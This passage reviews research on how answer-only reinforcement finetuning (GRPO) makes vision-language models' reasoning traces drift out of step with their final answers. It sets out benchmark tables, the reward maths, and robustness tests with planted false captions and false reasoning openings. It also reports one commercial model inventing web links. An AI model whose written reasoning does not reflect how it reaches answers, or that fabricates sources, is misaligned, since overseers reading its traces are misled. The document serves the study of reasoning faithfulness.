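Cao and colleagues found that inconsistency was lower on visual perception than on mathematics and puzzles, both during training and afterwards. They suggest that a model can often read the answer to a perception question straight from the picture, whereas mathematics and puzzles take several steps. They show the rates at each stage of training in a chart and summarise them in words: inconsistency persisted throughout and "often becomes more pronounced as training proceeds". For the finished models, they give exact inconsistency rates:

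| Benchmark | Task | Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | perception | 17.8% | 9.6% | 10.4% | 8.1% |
| MathVision | mathematics | 47.0% | 10.8% | 25.5% | 15.8% |
| MathVista | mathematics | 74.9% | 16.1% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| PuzzleVQA | puzzles | 100% | 30.2% | 32.7% | 16.3% |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | puzzles | 96.6% | 16.5% | 31.5% | 12.5% |

Within each model family, the larger model was more consistent on all five benchmarks. The table includes no models above 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether this trend continues in much larger models, but the trend is a reason not to assume that they would drift as far as the models tested.

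The smallest model could score 100% without contradicting itself on every puzzle, because Cao and colleagues also count a trace as inconsistent if their judge finds that it does not commit to one of the listed options. They note that small models may write incomplete or empty traces, and this model still answered 51.1% of the puzzles correctly. A model that had stopped reasoning altogether could therefore score 100% inconsistency here and 0% under the Apple rule, which passes empty traces.

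Responses without a readable answer cause a similar problem. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVision, Cao and colleagues report an inconsistency rate of 15.8% in their main results. Their breakdown into four kinds of response gives 1.5% correct but inconsistent and 59.2% wrong and inconsistent, a total of 60.7%, or almost four times the first figure. They do not explain the difference. Most likely, the first figure leaves out responses with no readable trace or answer, while the second counts them as inconsistent and wrong. The mathematics runs limited responses to 512 tokens, so long solutions may have been cut off during training.

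All four models had their highest inconsistency on PuzzleVQA, even though it was the test closest to the puzzles they had trained on. On AlgoPuzzleVQA, which contains a different kind of puzzle, all four had lower inconsistency and much lower accuracy. This fits the idea that answers and traces disagree most where training improves the answers most. But the two tests also differ in other ways, and the paper gives no inconsistency rates for the untrained models.

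The results of Kancheti and colleagues partly support this idea. Their plainly trained model gained the most accuracy over direct answering on MindCube, where it also had its highest inconsistency rate, 57.1%. Only 37.3% of the visual statements in its MindCube traces were correct. But its second-highest inconsistency rate, 44.0%, was on OmniSpatial, where its accuracy was only half a point higher than that of the untrained model when it reasoned before answering. Inconsistency can therefore be high on a benchmark where training doesn't improve accuracy much.

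These two benchmarks also account for much of the overall rate. If the overall rate is 26.1%, the other five must average between about 11% and 16%, depending on whether benchmarks or questions are weighted equally. The same model could show much less or much more drift on a different mix of benchmarks.

### Training with misleading and helpful text

Zhao and colleagues at Apple tested whether the models did badly on prompts with misleading text only because they had never seen any in training. For each spatial and counting question, they had Qwen3 write two captions, such as "This is an image where the cat is looking to the left", and two opening sentences for the model's own reasoning. One of each pair supported the correct answer and the other supported a randomly chosen wrong option. During training, each of the four had a 10% chance of appearing with the question, and the remaining 60%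 of prompts were unchanged.

The added captions were deliberately mixed, with equal numbers of helpful and misleading ones. If every caption had been wrong, the model could have earned rewards by always rejecting them. With the mixture, neither always trusting nor always rejecting captions works, and the model does better if it checks the picture.

After this training, accuracy with a misleading caption in the prompt came close to its normal level, while models trained without added text lost much more. Accuracy on ordinary prompts remained comparable. The improvement was smaller when the misleading text was the start of the model's own reasoning, although the model had seen both types equally often in training. Zhao and colleagues speculate that a caption serves as side information, while the model's own reasoning so far influences it much more strongly because it generates each new token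 as a continuation of that text.

At several checkpoints in this run, the model sometimes described the scene afresh before answering, which could help it overcome a misleading caption. This behaviour is called "resetting". In one test, the question was whether a lamp or some books were closer to a set of shelves, and the caption wrongly suggested the books. The model wrote that it needed to consider the spatial arrangement, described the position of each object, placed the lamp between the books and the shelves, and answered "lamp". In other cases, the new description only paraphrased the misleading caption.

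The added text did not stop consistency from declining. On prompts with misleading captions, this run had a larger share of responses that were both correct and consistent than the other two runs, but that share still fell behind accuracy as training continued. Consistency on ordinary prompts declined in this run too. A model can therefore learn to resist a misleading caption without learning to write a trace that matches its answer. The reward in this run still did not depend on what the trace concluded.

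### Growing confidence in the answer

Zhao and colleagues also measured how certain the models were of their answers at each checkpoint. For a multiple-choice question, they took the probabilities that the model gave to the option letters and computed the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the options add up to 1. Entropy is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If a model gives one option 70% and three others 10% each, the entropy is about 1.36 bits. If the first option then rises to 97% and the others fall to 1% each, the entropy drops to about 0.24 bits. The model still favours the same answer, so its accuracy would not change.

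Entropy fell steadily in all three runs. Earlier research found the same effect in text-only models, so it is not specific to models that process images. The run with added text reached the lowest entropy on both ordinary prompts and those with misleading captions. Entropy was much higher when the researchers suppressed the reasoning or started it with a misleading statement, but it still fell over training. None of the runs included prompts with suppressed reasoning, so the models became more certain even on a type of prompt they were not trained on.

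Without a reasoning trace, the models' measured certainty increased, but their accuracy rose only modestly and unevenly. These results do not establish that the models became overconfident. Zhao and colleagues describe the certainty measurement as covering correct answers, so it does not show whether the models also became more certain of their mistakes.

Low entropy doesn't show whether the model's certainty came from its reasoning trace. Consistency and entropy fell during the same runs, but none of the experiments changed one to test its effect on the other.

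As a model becomes more certain, its responses to the same question are more often all right or all wrong, and under GRPO it learns almost nothing from such groups. Cao and colleagues note that, late in training, responses to the same question often differ little in correctness but considerably in consistency. A reward based only on the answer makes no use of the differences in consistency.

### Variation between runs

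Training the same model on the same data twice can give different results, because the order of the questions and the sampled responses depend on a random seed. Zhao and colleagues warn that results sometimes differed more between seeds than between their datasets.

This warning weakens some of their findings more than others. They report that adding geometry problems improved accuracy on most of the spatial benchmarks, but a difference like this between datasets could come from random seeds. They also suggest that the geometry problems helped the model ground its answers in the picture, but they measured only accuracy and consistency. The decline in consistency is better supported because it appeared with all three datasets. Two other groups then found growing inconsistency with their own data and judges.

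The drift appears across different set-ups, which also rules out some simple explanations. It can occur without a warm start, since Zhao and colleagues did not use one, and without removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model, since Kancheti and colleagues kept a small one. Longer training alone does not explain the drift either. When Kancheti and colleagues trained from the same checkpoint with a method that also enforced consistency and grounding, the model's inconsistency rate stayed near or below its original level.

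However, the three studies are not fully independent. All of them used Qwen models, GRPO, questions from the SAT family of spatial datasets, and CVBench as a test. Their judges also vary in quality. Zhao and colleagues compared theirs with human annotators. In their validation section, Kancheti and colleagues checked whether two models agree on which answers are correct, which does not measure how well GPT-5.4 judges consistency.

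The drift may not occur in every run. Zhao and colleagues write that consistency "generally" decreases, and Cao and colleagues write that inconsistency "often" grows. Any runs in which consistency held steady or improved would be worth identifying, because rewarding only the answer would have been enough to keep their traces consistent. Cao and colleagues also start their comparison at an early checkpoint instead of the untrained model, so they would miss any change in the first steps.

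All three trajectories show how consistency changed. Kancheti and colleagues measured their plainly trained model's visual grounding only at the end of training, and none of the groups edited reasoning traces at successive checkpoints to test whether the answers changed to match.

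## How trained models respond to misleading captions and reasoning

To see how much reasoning traces influence answers, Zhao and colleagues inserted false statements into the prompts and traces of five published models. They also had the models answer without reasoning. The picture always showed the correct answer, so a model that checked it could have ignored the false text.

### The models and the tests

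All five models start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct but were trained differently. SpaceR and Video-R1 were trained largely on videos, and SpaceR also generates a map of where the objects are. DeepSeek-R1 helped produce example traces for Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker. ViGoRL-Spatial's rewards tie reasoning steps to image coordinates.

The questions came from five spatial benchmarks. 3DSRBench covers height, location and orientation in three dimensions, CVBench covers counting, depth and distance, and WhatsUp covers where one object is relative to another. SpatialMM has two parts: about 2,000 questions on one or two objects, and about 310 open-ended questions that take at least two steps. For each question, the experimenters chose a wrong answer and built false text around it in two ways:

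- A false caption goes before the question. For example, "This is an image with five chairs" precedes a question about how many chairs there are.
- A false opening goes at the start of the model's own trace. It restates the question and describes the picture wrongly, and the model has to continue from there.

They also ran each version with a corrective phrase added, either "But I could be wrong" after the caption or "but I think" after the opening. In the last test, they suppressed the reasoning, as they had with their own checkpoints.

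### One question from prompt to output

One SpatialMM question asks where the yellow apples are from the camera's perspective: top, back, bottom right or middle. The correct answer is bottom right. The experimenters began SpaceR's reasoning trace with the claim that the apples were at the top.

SpaceR's reasoning followed the misleading text. The model wrote that the picture was divided into four boxes, with the yellow apples in the top box and red apples in the others, and concluded that the yellow apples were at the top. It then answered "bottom right". This answer counts as correct, but the judge model should mark the response as inconsistent. SpaceR may have guessed, but it more likely took the answer directly from the picture.

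The models responded to false captions in more varied ways. When the caption placed a cat lower than a boat, VLAA-Thinker never mentioned the caption. It described the cat on a bench and the boat on the water, and correctly chose the boat. When asked whether some books or some shelves were closer to the camera, ViGoRL-Spatial adopted a false caption and chose the shelves. With the corrective phrase added, it correctly answered "books", but its trace still supported the shelves and gave coordinates at each step.

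### How far accuracy fell

Both kinds of false text lowered accuracy substantially, and the corrective phrases recovered part of the loss. Zhao and colleagues published these results as charts without values, so exact drops for each model and benchmark are not available. They found the same pattern on three more general benchmarks. On two of these, MME-RealWorld-Lite and V\*, accuracy nearly collapsed for several models after a false opening, while other models held up moderately well. False captions affected the models more evenly.

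The drops in accuracy came from what the text claimed, not from the presence of extra text. A neutral caption, "This is an image", left accuracy almost unchanged, while a correct caption or a correct opening raised it substantially. Adding the corrective phrases to correct text lowered accuracy, so these phrases work at least partly by making the model reject whatever text came before them. The recovery after false text therefore does not show that the model looked at the picture again, since on a question with only two options it can answer correctly just by rejecting the false one.

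The table gives exact figures for a different task, in which the model draws a box around an object that a sentence describes. The false text placed the object on the wrong side of the picture. Overlap is the area shared by the model's box and the correct box, divided by their combined area. The table shows how many of each model's boxes had an overlap of at least 0.5 when the prompts were ordinary, and how much of its average overlap each model lost when they contained false text.

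| Model | Overlap of at least 0.5, ordinary prompt | Overlap lost, false caption | Overlap lost, false opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before finetuning | 86.4% | 6% | not tested |
| VLAA-Thinker | 86.1% | 6% | 22% |
| Vision-R1 | 62.4% | 13% | 11% |
| SpaceR | 75.6% | 39% | 80% |
| Video-R1 | 49.7% | 52% | 19% |

A false caption hurt three of the four finetuned models more than it hurt the original model. Video-R1 often followed the caption, with 70% of its boxes moving towards the wrong side. With a false opening, SpaceR lost most of its overlap, but only 45% of its boxes moved in the suggested direction, no more than chance could produce. Its localisation seems to have broken down in general.

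SpaceR's result is surprising because it was among the models that best resisted false openings on multiple-choice questions. Vision-R1 did badly on those questions but lost the least here. Resistance to a false opening therefore depends on the task, so a ranking from multiple-choice questions may not apply to other tasks.

### Accuracy without reasoning

Suppressing the reasoning had little effect on accuracy. Each cell below gives accuracy with ordinary reasoning, then with suppressed reasoning. The last column is the unweighted average of the five benchmarks.

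| Model | 3DSRBench | CVBench | SpatialMM, objects | SpatialMM, multi-step | WhatsUp | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceR | 56.7 / 55.3 | 78.1 / 76.8 | 72.2 / 72.1 | 54.4 / 60.5 | 96.8 / 96.7 | 71.6 / 72.3 |
| Video-R1 | 56.6 / 56.8 | 72.7 / 73.0 | 69.5 / 69.0 | 50.2 / 49.2 | 94.6 / 93.9 | 68.7 / 68.4 |
| Vision-R1 | 54.2 / 53.7 | 73.8 / 73.2 | 68.7 / 66.5 | 54.4 / 54.4 | 95.0 / 95.2 | 69.2 / 68.6 |
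| VLAA-Thinker | 57.6 / 56.4 | 77.0 / 77.5 | 71.4 / 71.1 | 58.3 / 59.6 | 97.4 / 98.0 | 72.3 / 72.5 |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | 53.3 / 54.6 | 82.3 / 83.8 | 70.4 / 71.3 | 56.0 / 61.2 | 94.4 / 96.7 | 71.3 / 73.5 |

Of the 25 changes, 21 are smaller than two points. The two largest are gains by SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial on the multi-step questions, where reasoning should help most. That set is small, so the gains amount to 19 and 16 questions. Zhao and colleagues write that Video-R1 and Vision-R1 changed the most, but their table does not support this.

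In the paper's own training runs, most of the accuracy gain disappeared when the models answered without a reasoning trace. The published models had less gain to lose, because none averaged higher on ordinary prompts than the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which averaged 72.4%. The effect of removing reasoning also varied more on the general benchmarks. VLAA-Thinker lost 6.4 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite and Video-R1 lost 5.8 on V\*, while Vision-R1 gained 4.2 on MME-RealWorld-Lite.

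When the models could not write a reasoning trace, their accuracy on the spatial benchmarks barely changed, but they became less certain of their answers. Uncertainty rose for every model on all four benchmarks where the experimenters measured it. On CVBench, for example, the entropy of VLAA-Thinker's answers rose from 0.02 to 1.14.

A model can be misled by its reasoning trace even if it doesn't need the trace to answer accurately. Vision-R1 was about as accurate without reasoning as with it, but when its trace began with false reasoning, its probability for the correct option fell close to zero.

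### Robustness and inconsistency

After a false opening, many of the correct answers contradicted their reasoning traces, as in the apple example. The *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* reports that the most robust models, including SpaceR, ViGoRL-Spatial and Video-R1, were also the most inconsistent. VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 more often followed the false opening to a wrong answer, so their responses were more consistent.

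The test's design produces much of this pattern. A model that continues the false opening is consistent but wrong if its answer follows that reasoning, and right but inconsistent if it answers from the picture. To be both right and consistent, its trace has to move from the false conclusion to the correct one. The judge considers only the last conclusion in the trace, so the model can either say explicitly that the opening was wrong or just describe the scene again correctly.

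For example, suppose two models each correct their traces on 20% of questions and keep the false conclusion on the rest. If the first model gives that false conclusion as its answer on the remaining questions, its accuracy is 20% and none of its responses are inconsistent. If the second ignores its trace and answers 80% of all questions correctly, at least 60% of its responses must be inconsistent. Among models that correct their traces equally often, the more accurate one must give more correct answers that are inconsistent with their traces.

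A drop in accuracy after a false opening also suggests that the answer depends causally on the reasoning trace, because the answer changed when the trace did. By that measure, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 are the more faithful models, although the experimenters wrote part of the trace. In this test, a model can depend strongly on its trace and still be highly accurate only if it corrects the trace before answering.

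The models only occasionally corrected the misleading reasoning. Given an opening that said a boat was far from some potted plants, Vision-R1 wrote "Wait, no, wait", produced what looked like a quoted description of the picture with the boat close to the plants, and reasoned about the contradiction before choosing the right answer. Other corrections relied on general knowledge. For instance, one model could reason that a kite is usually high in the sky and so is unlikely to be lower than a volleyball.

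The results on ordinary prompts are better evidence of a link between robustness and inconsistency. With no false text in the prompt or trace, any contradiction comes from the model itself, and a model can be both right and consistent without correcting anything. Zhao and colleagues found that the most robust models were the most inconsistent here too, though again they only plotted the rates. A plausible explanation is that these models' answers depend only loosely on their traces, which would allow contradictions on ordinary prompts and limit the damage when someone tampers with the trace.

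However, this comparison involves only five models. If robustness and inconsistency were unrelated, the three most robust models would also be the three most inconsistent one time in ten. The models' training also differed in several ways, so the comparison cannot show which part of the training increased inconsistency.

False captions provide a further check because the model writes the whole trace itself. Inconsistency was lower than with false openings, but about 10–15% of responses still gave a correct answer that didn't match the trace. Most wrong answers did match their traces, in which the model accepted the caption and reasoned from it. Most correct answers came with traces that never mentioned the caption, so they don't show that the model noticed the conflict between the caption and the picture.

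### What confidence predicts

False text could make a model unsure or make it confident in the wrong answer. To distinguish these effects, Zhao and colleagues measured the correct option's share of the total probability each model assigned to the answer options. This share stayed fairly high for SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial after false text, though their entropy changed. For VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, it fell close to zero after a false opening while entropy changed only moderately, so these two models were mostly confident in wrong answers. Adding the phrase "but I think" restored much of the lost probability.

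They then tested whether a model's confidence on the ordinary prompt predicts which questions it will still get right after the prompt changes. They report this as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model still gets right had a higher score than a randomly chosen one it gets wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores here are the probability of the correct option on the ordinary prompt:

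| Change to the prompt | SpaceR | ViGoRL-Spatial | Video-R1 | VLAA-Thinker | Vision-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed reasoning | 0.958 | 0.899 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.818 |
| False opening | 0.945 | 0.805 | 0.883 | 0.611 | 0.637 |
| False caption | 0.722 | 0.670 | 0.732 | 0.635 | 0.653 |

If the three robust models strongly favoured the correct option before a false opening, they usually still chose it afterwards. Zhao and colleagues call these models "stubborn experts". For the other two, earlier confidence predicted the answer only slightly better than guessing. When the false text was a caption, earlier confidence was a weak predictor for all five models.

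The paper overstates the contrast between the two groups by comparing SpaceR's 0.958, which is based on probability, with a value of 0.565 for Vision-R1 that is based on entropy. On the same measure and test as SpaceR, Vision-R1 scores 0.818. It is also unclear whether the analysis includes questions that a model got wrong on the ordinary prompt. If it does, a high score partly reflects questions that were already hard for the model.

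Computing this probability requires knowing the correct option, so nobody can use it in practice to filter out unreliable answers. Entropy can be computed without knowing the correct option, but it predicted robustness less well in 14 of the 15 comparisons. For Vision-R1 with a false caption, entropy's score was 0.487, slightly worse than guessing.

### Letting the model say it is unsure

Some failures might have occurred only because the models had to choose an option even when the prompt confused them, so the experimenters added the option "I'm not sure" and told the models to choose it if they were uncertain. This did not solve the problem. Average accuracy mostly fell, by up to 6.4 points for SpaceR after a false opening.

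If "I'm not sure" counts as a wrong answer, some loss of accuracy is expected, so when the models chose it matters more than the loss itself. On ordinary prompts, SpaceR chose it 6.3% of the time and lost almost no accuracy, which suggests that it mostly chose it on questions it would have got wrong anyway. After a false opening, SpaceR chose it only 3.4% of the time, although it had more reason to be unsure. Its accuracy fell by more than 3.4 percentage points, so the new option must also have changed some of its other answers.

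Vision-R1 chose "I'm not sure" only 0.7% of the time after a false opening and 0.3% after a false caption. This fits the probability results, in which false text left it confident in the wrong answer. In some cases, models chose "I'm not sure" more often when a corrective phrase followed the false text. For example, SpaceR's rate with a false caption rose from 6.7% to 12.3%. However, these averages vary widely between benchmarks.

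### Comparison with commercial models

Zhao and colleagues ran similar tests on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All four lost less accuracy than the open models when given false text, and a corrective phrase often brought them close to their normal accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the four, was the most accurate and robust on every benchmark. The commercial models' answers also matched their reasoning traces much more often than the open models' answers did.

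When they did fail, they often failed in a different way. Gemini 2.5 Pro received a picture of four bananas with a caption that said there were none. It counted four, noted the contradiction, decided that the user wanted it to treat the caption as a premise, and answered "0". The answer is wrong, but the trace describes the picture correctly and explains the answer. In another case, the same model concluded that a caption about two cats was false because one of the cats was a reflection. After false openings, it sometimes invented web links to enlarged parts of the picture.

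In their conference abstract, Zhao and colleagues infer that the open models' weakness comes from current reinforcement finetuning methods and is not inherent in the task. Differences between the two sets of tests weaken this inference.

The false-opening test differed between the open and commercial models. The experimenters wrote the false text directly into the open models' responses. They could not do that with the commercial models, so they put the text in the prompt and insisted that the model start its reasoning with it. The commercial models usually complied, but the false text still came from the user, much as a caption does. The caption test was more similar across the two groups, and the commercial models were more robust on it too.

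The commercial and open models also differed in what counted as the trace. The prompt asked the commercial models to write their reasoning between tags, and the judge compared that text with the answer. But these models also reason before they write their visible response, and their makers do not show that reasoning in full. The tagged text may therefore be an explanation written after the model has chosen an answer, which would make it easy to match the two. For the open models, the tagged text is the only written reasoning. The judge also passes any response with an empty trace, and the paper doesn't say how often the commercial models left it empty.

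The commercial models sometimes returned nothing or refused to answer, and the experimenters excluded those responses when they calculated accuracy. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and returns nothing for five would therefore score 84% instead of 80%. The paper does not report how many responses were excluded, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Even a fair comparison would not identify the cause of the gap, because OpenAI and Google have not disclosed the rewards, training data or size of these models, and any of these could explain it. Even among the small Qwen models tested, the larger ones were more consistent. The commercial results show that models can answer these questions accurately despite false captions, but not that a 7-billion-parameter model could do so, or that a model trained only on whether its answers are correct would keep its reasoning consistent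 with them.

The box-drawing test provides more direct evidence from one pair of open models. When given a false caption, InternVL3-8B lost 20% of its overlap, while SenseNova-SI, its finetuned version for spatial questions, lost only 2%. Further training can therefore make a model of this size much harder to mislead, although SenseNova-SI was not trained to write its reasoning between tags before answering.

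## Why a reward for the answer alone lets reasoning and answer separate

A model's trace can support one option while its final answer is a different, correct one. GRPO does not penalize this contradiction because it applies a single advantage, which depends on the answer, to the whole response. This explains why contradictory traces survive training but not why they become more common, a question on which the evidence is weaker.

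### One group of five rollouts

The invented photo shows a laptop with a mug on its left and a plant on its right. The model answers the question "Which object is to the left of the laptop?" five times, always in the required format. Under the Apple rule, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.1.

| Rollout | Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mug is left of the laptop. So it is the mug. | mug | 1 | +0.82 |
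| 2 | The plant is left of the laptop. So it is the plant. | mug | 1 | +0.82 |
| 3 | A cat sits by the mug, left of the laptop. So it is the mug. | mug | 1 | +0.82 |
| 4 | The mug is left of the laptop. So it is the mug. | plant | 0.1 | −1.22 |
| 5 | The plant is left of the laptop. So it is the plant. | plant | 0.1 | −1.22 |

The mean reward is 0.64 and the standard deviation is 0.441, so the advantage is (1 − 0.64) / 0.441 = 0.82 for a correct rollout and (0.1 − 0.64) / 0.441 = −1.22 for a wrong one. Rollout 1 has a sound trace, rollout 2 contradicts itself, and rollout 3 describes a cat that isn't in the photo, but all three get the same advantage.

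At the first update on this group, leaving aside any penalty for moving away from the reference model, each token contributes the following to the change in the model's parameters, up to a constant:

$$\frac{\hat{A}_i}{n_i}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid x,\, o_{i,<t})$$

Each token's gradient points in the direction that makes that token more likely, and it is multiplied by the same factor for every token in the rollout. In rollout 3, "cat" gets the same positive weight as "mug" in the answer tags. In rollout 2, every word of the argument for the plant gets a positive weight, while in rollout 4 a correct description of the photo gets a negative one. A reward that also rewarded cropping the image would have the same problem, unless something checked what the model wrote about the crop.

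Rollouts 1 and 4 contain the same trace, so if they are equally long, the two pushes on it add up to 0.82 − 1.22, or about −0.41. The same happens to the trace shared by rollouts 2 and 5. Only the trace about the cat gets a positive push overall.

In a small group of traces, training can reinforce the mention of an invented cat by chance. Over thousands of groups, the cat will appear about as often before wrong answers as before right ones, so the updates for and against mentioning it will roughly cancel out. Over many groups, training reinforces the features of a trace that appear more often with right answers than with wrong ones, whether or not they are true.

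### When the reward favours sound traces

A reward that ignores the trace can still improve it, if good traces lead to right answers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a theorem about GRPO. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts with a correct trace, meaning one that is logically accurate and complete. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a right answer after a correct trace and $\beta$ the chance after an incorrect one. With a reward of 1 or 0 and a large group, the average advantages are

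$$\text{correct trace: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{incorrect trace: } \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, training on average makes correct traces more likely.

The strength of this effect depends on how much the trace matters to the answer. Suppose half the traces are correct. On a hard algebra problem, $\alpha$ might be 0.9 and $\beta$ 0.3, which gives correct traces an average advantage of 0.61. On a question the model can answer at a glance, $\alpha$ might be 0.8 and $\beta$ 0.75, which reduces the advantage to 0.06. The advantage is zero when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal and negative when $\beta$ is larger, in which case the reward favours incorrect traces. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail in this way when a model's biases produce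 the right answer.

Their experiments cover text-only mathematics, where the assumption is most plausible. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and had a smaller model check its reasoning traces. Among responses with a correct answer, the share with a correct trace rose from the first training steps, but slowly. On the easier training questions, the model eventually got almost every answer right, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

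The theorem doesn't depend on what "correct" means. Wen and colleagues apply it to long and short traces to explain why responses grow longer during training. It can also be applied to consistency, with $\alpha$ as the chance that a consistent response has the right answer and $\beta$ as the chance that an inconsistent one does.

In Cao and colleagues' four-way breakdown of PuzzleVQA responses, their trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly in 75% of the consistent responses and 78% of the inconsistent ones. By this estimate, the reward did not favour consistency on puzzles and may have slightly discouraged it. On CVBench, the perception test, 80% of the consistent responses were right. The model's overall accuracy implies that roughly half of the inconsistent ones were right, so the reward should have favoured consistency there. The model's inconsistency rate was indeed twice as high on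 PuzzleVQA as on CVBench.

This is only a rough check, because GRPO compares responses to the same question, while these percentages pool questions that differ widely in difficulty. The percentages also come from the finished model's test answers, not from the rollouts used to train it.

### A direct route to the answer

One proposed explanation for the rise in inconsistency is that the model gets better at producing the answer directly from the question and the picture, so the answer depends less on the trace's conclusion. Cao and colleagues similarly suggest that answer-level rewards may teach the model shortcuts, but they did not test this.

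It is established that the model can use the picture and the question when it generates the answer, and that the reward does not depend on how it reached that answer. The inference is that answers that bypass a poor reasoning trace earn more reward than answers that follow it, and that training therefore strengthens the model's tendency to bypass such traces.

A model's reasoning and answer can separate when it doesn't need the reasoning to answer, and small VLMs often answer spatial questions better without reasoning. In tests by Kancheti and colleagues, prompting the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason first lowered its accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by about 4.5 points on average. The largest drop, 7.7 points, was on the three-dimensional part of CVBench. The 3-billion-parameter version did worse with reasoning on six of the seven.

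*Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026), by members of the same group, reports this effect across seventeen models and thirteen datasets. It attributes the effect to reasoning traces in which the model makes up visual details from what is typical in text instead of reading them off the image.

A gap of about 4.5 points means that the questions only the direct answer gets right outnumber those only the reasoned answer gets right by about 4.5 in every 100. When only the direct answer is right, a rollout that writes a poor trace but still gives the direct answer gets the full reward, while one that follows its trace to the wrong answer does not. Early in training, the model can therefore gain reward by ignoring its traces or by writing better ones, and the numbers do not show which is easier to learn.

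The warm start and plain GRPO left the model only about one point above direct answering, which fits the idea that it kept its direct answers and learned to write a trace alongside them. Five published reasoning models built on the same original model averaged between 46.8% and 63.4% on the same benchmarks, all below the original model's direct answers. However, the trained model's similar average to direct answering does not show that it reaches its answers in the same way. It could also have learned to reason well enough to recover the accuracy it had lost by reasoning.

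### Evidence from text-only models

Testing the explanation properly requires measuring how much the answer depends on the trace before and after training. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) did this with text-only models in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks, mostly puzzles, geometry and algorithmic exercises, with a reward for the answer.

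Their measure of dependence is a finer version of the early-answering test. They cut the trace off after each token and computed the probability that the model would still give its final answer. The score, Causal Importance of Reasoning, is the average distance between that probability and the one after the full trace:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(p_k \,\|\, p_T\big)$$

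Here $p_k$ is the probability of the answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

The score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks. Yu and colleagues then trained new copies of the model to answer directly, with all other settings unchanged. Direct answering did about 5 points better on average on tasks where the reasoning model's traces had ended up with little influence and were too vague for another model to follow. On the other tasks, reasoning did 18 points better. The model had therefore kept using its traces where they helped, and had learned the remaining tasks about as well as it could have without them.

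In one low-scoring task, the model has to apply a series of operations to a matrix. Its accuracy improved, but its traces shrank to general plans without the intermediate matrices. Yu and colleagues also found that the score reliably rose only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. This fits the theorem, since a large improvement is more likely where the model cannot get the answer without working it out.

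These results support the idea that answers can become less dependent on traces while accuracy rises, but this does not always happen, since the score did not fall on about half of the tasks. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) gives a further reason to doubt that models generally shift towards direct answers. In its experiments, three language models were trained in a mode without separate reasoning, and their responses became more like reasoning. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a judge rated the trained model's response as more reasoning-like than the original's in 94% of comparisons. When reasoning helps a model solve a problem, a reward for the answer can bring reasoning back even in a mode meant to exclude it.

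For VLMs, the strongest evidence against the simplest version of the explanation comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose trained models lost most of their accuracy gain when they could not write a trace. This result is still consistent with a weaker version, in which the model uses the descriptions in its trace and only the trace's conclusion no longer affects the answer.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

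When the answer from Cao and colleagues' model contradicted its reasoning on PuzzleVQA, the answer was right 78% of the time. If the model had finished its reasoning and then picked another option by accident, its answers would usually have been wrong. With four options, a random switch away from a wrong conclusion would be right one time in three, and a switch away from a right conclusion would never be right. Something other than the written conclusion was therefore guiding these answers, usually to the right option.

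One of their examples shows a kangaroo inside overlapping shapes. The plainly trained model wrote that the kangaroo was in the square and the triangle but not the circle. It then chose option B, the correct answer, which places the kangaroo in the circle and the square but not the triangle. The trace was wrong about two of the three shapes, so the model probably didn't work out the answer from it.

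Such cases fit the direct route, but they do not prove that the model bases its answer on the picture. It could instead have learned which answers are common in a certain type of puzzle. To tell these two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to change the picture and see whether the answer changed too.

The pattern also does not always hold. In another example, the model had to find the one arrangement of cubes that it could not make by moving a single cube. In its trace, it judged all five options impossible to make, then chose A, which was wrong. Most of the inconsistent responses in the same group's MathVision breakdown were also wrong, although that count probably includes responses with no readable answer.

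### Why mathematics and puzzles drift more

Cao and colleagues found more inconsistency between reasoning and answer on mathematics and puzzles, where the reasoning should matter most, than on perception questions. If a direct route to the answer caused this inconsistency, perception questions should show the most of it.

Part of the explanation may be that an inconsistency rate counts an answer that bypasses the trace only when the trace reaches a different conclusion. Suppose 80% of answers to perception questions bypass the trace, but the trace agrees with 90% of them. The inconsistency rate is then 8%. If only 40% of puzzle answers bypass the trace, but 40% of those traces reach a different conclusion, the rate is 16%, even though the puzzle answers depend on the trace more. These figures are invented, but the resulting rates are close to the real ones for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on CVBench and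 PuzzleVQA.

The reasoning and the answer are more likely to disagree when the reasoning is long. If a trace has five steps and each is independently right 95% of the time, all five are right only 77% of the time. A perception trace often has only one or two steps.

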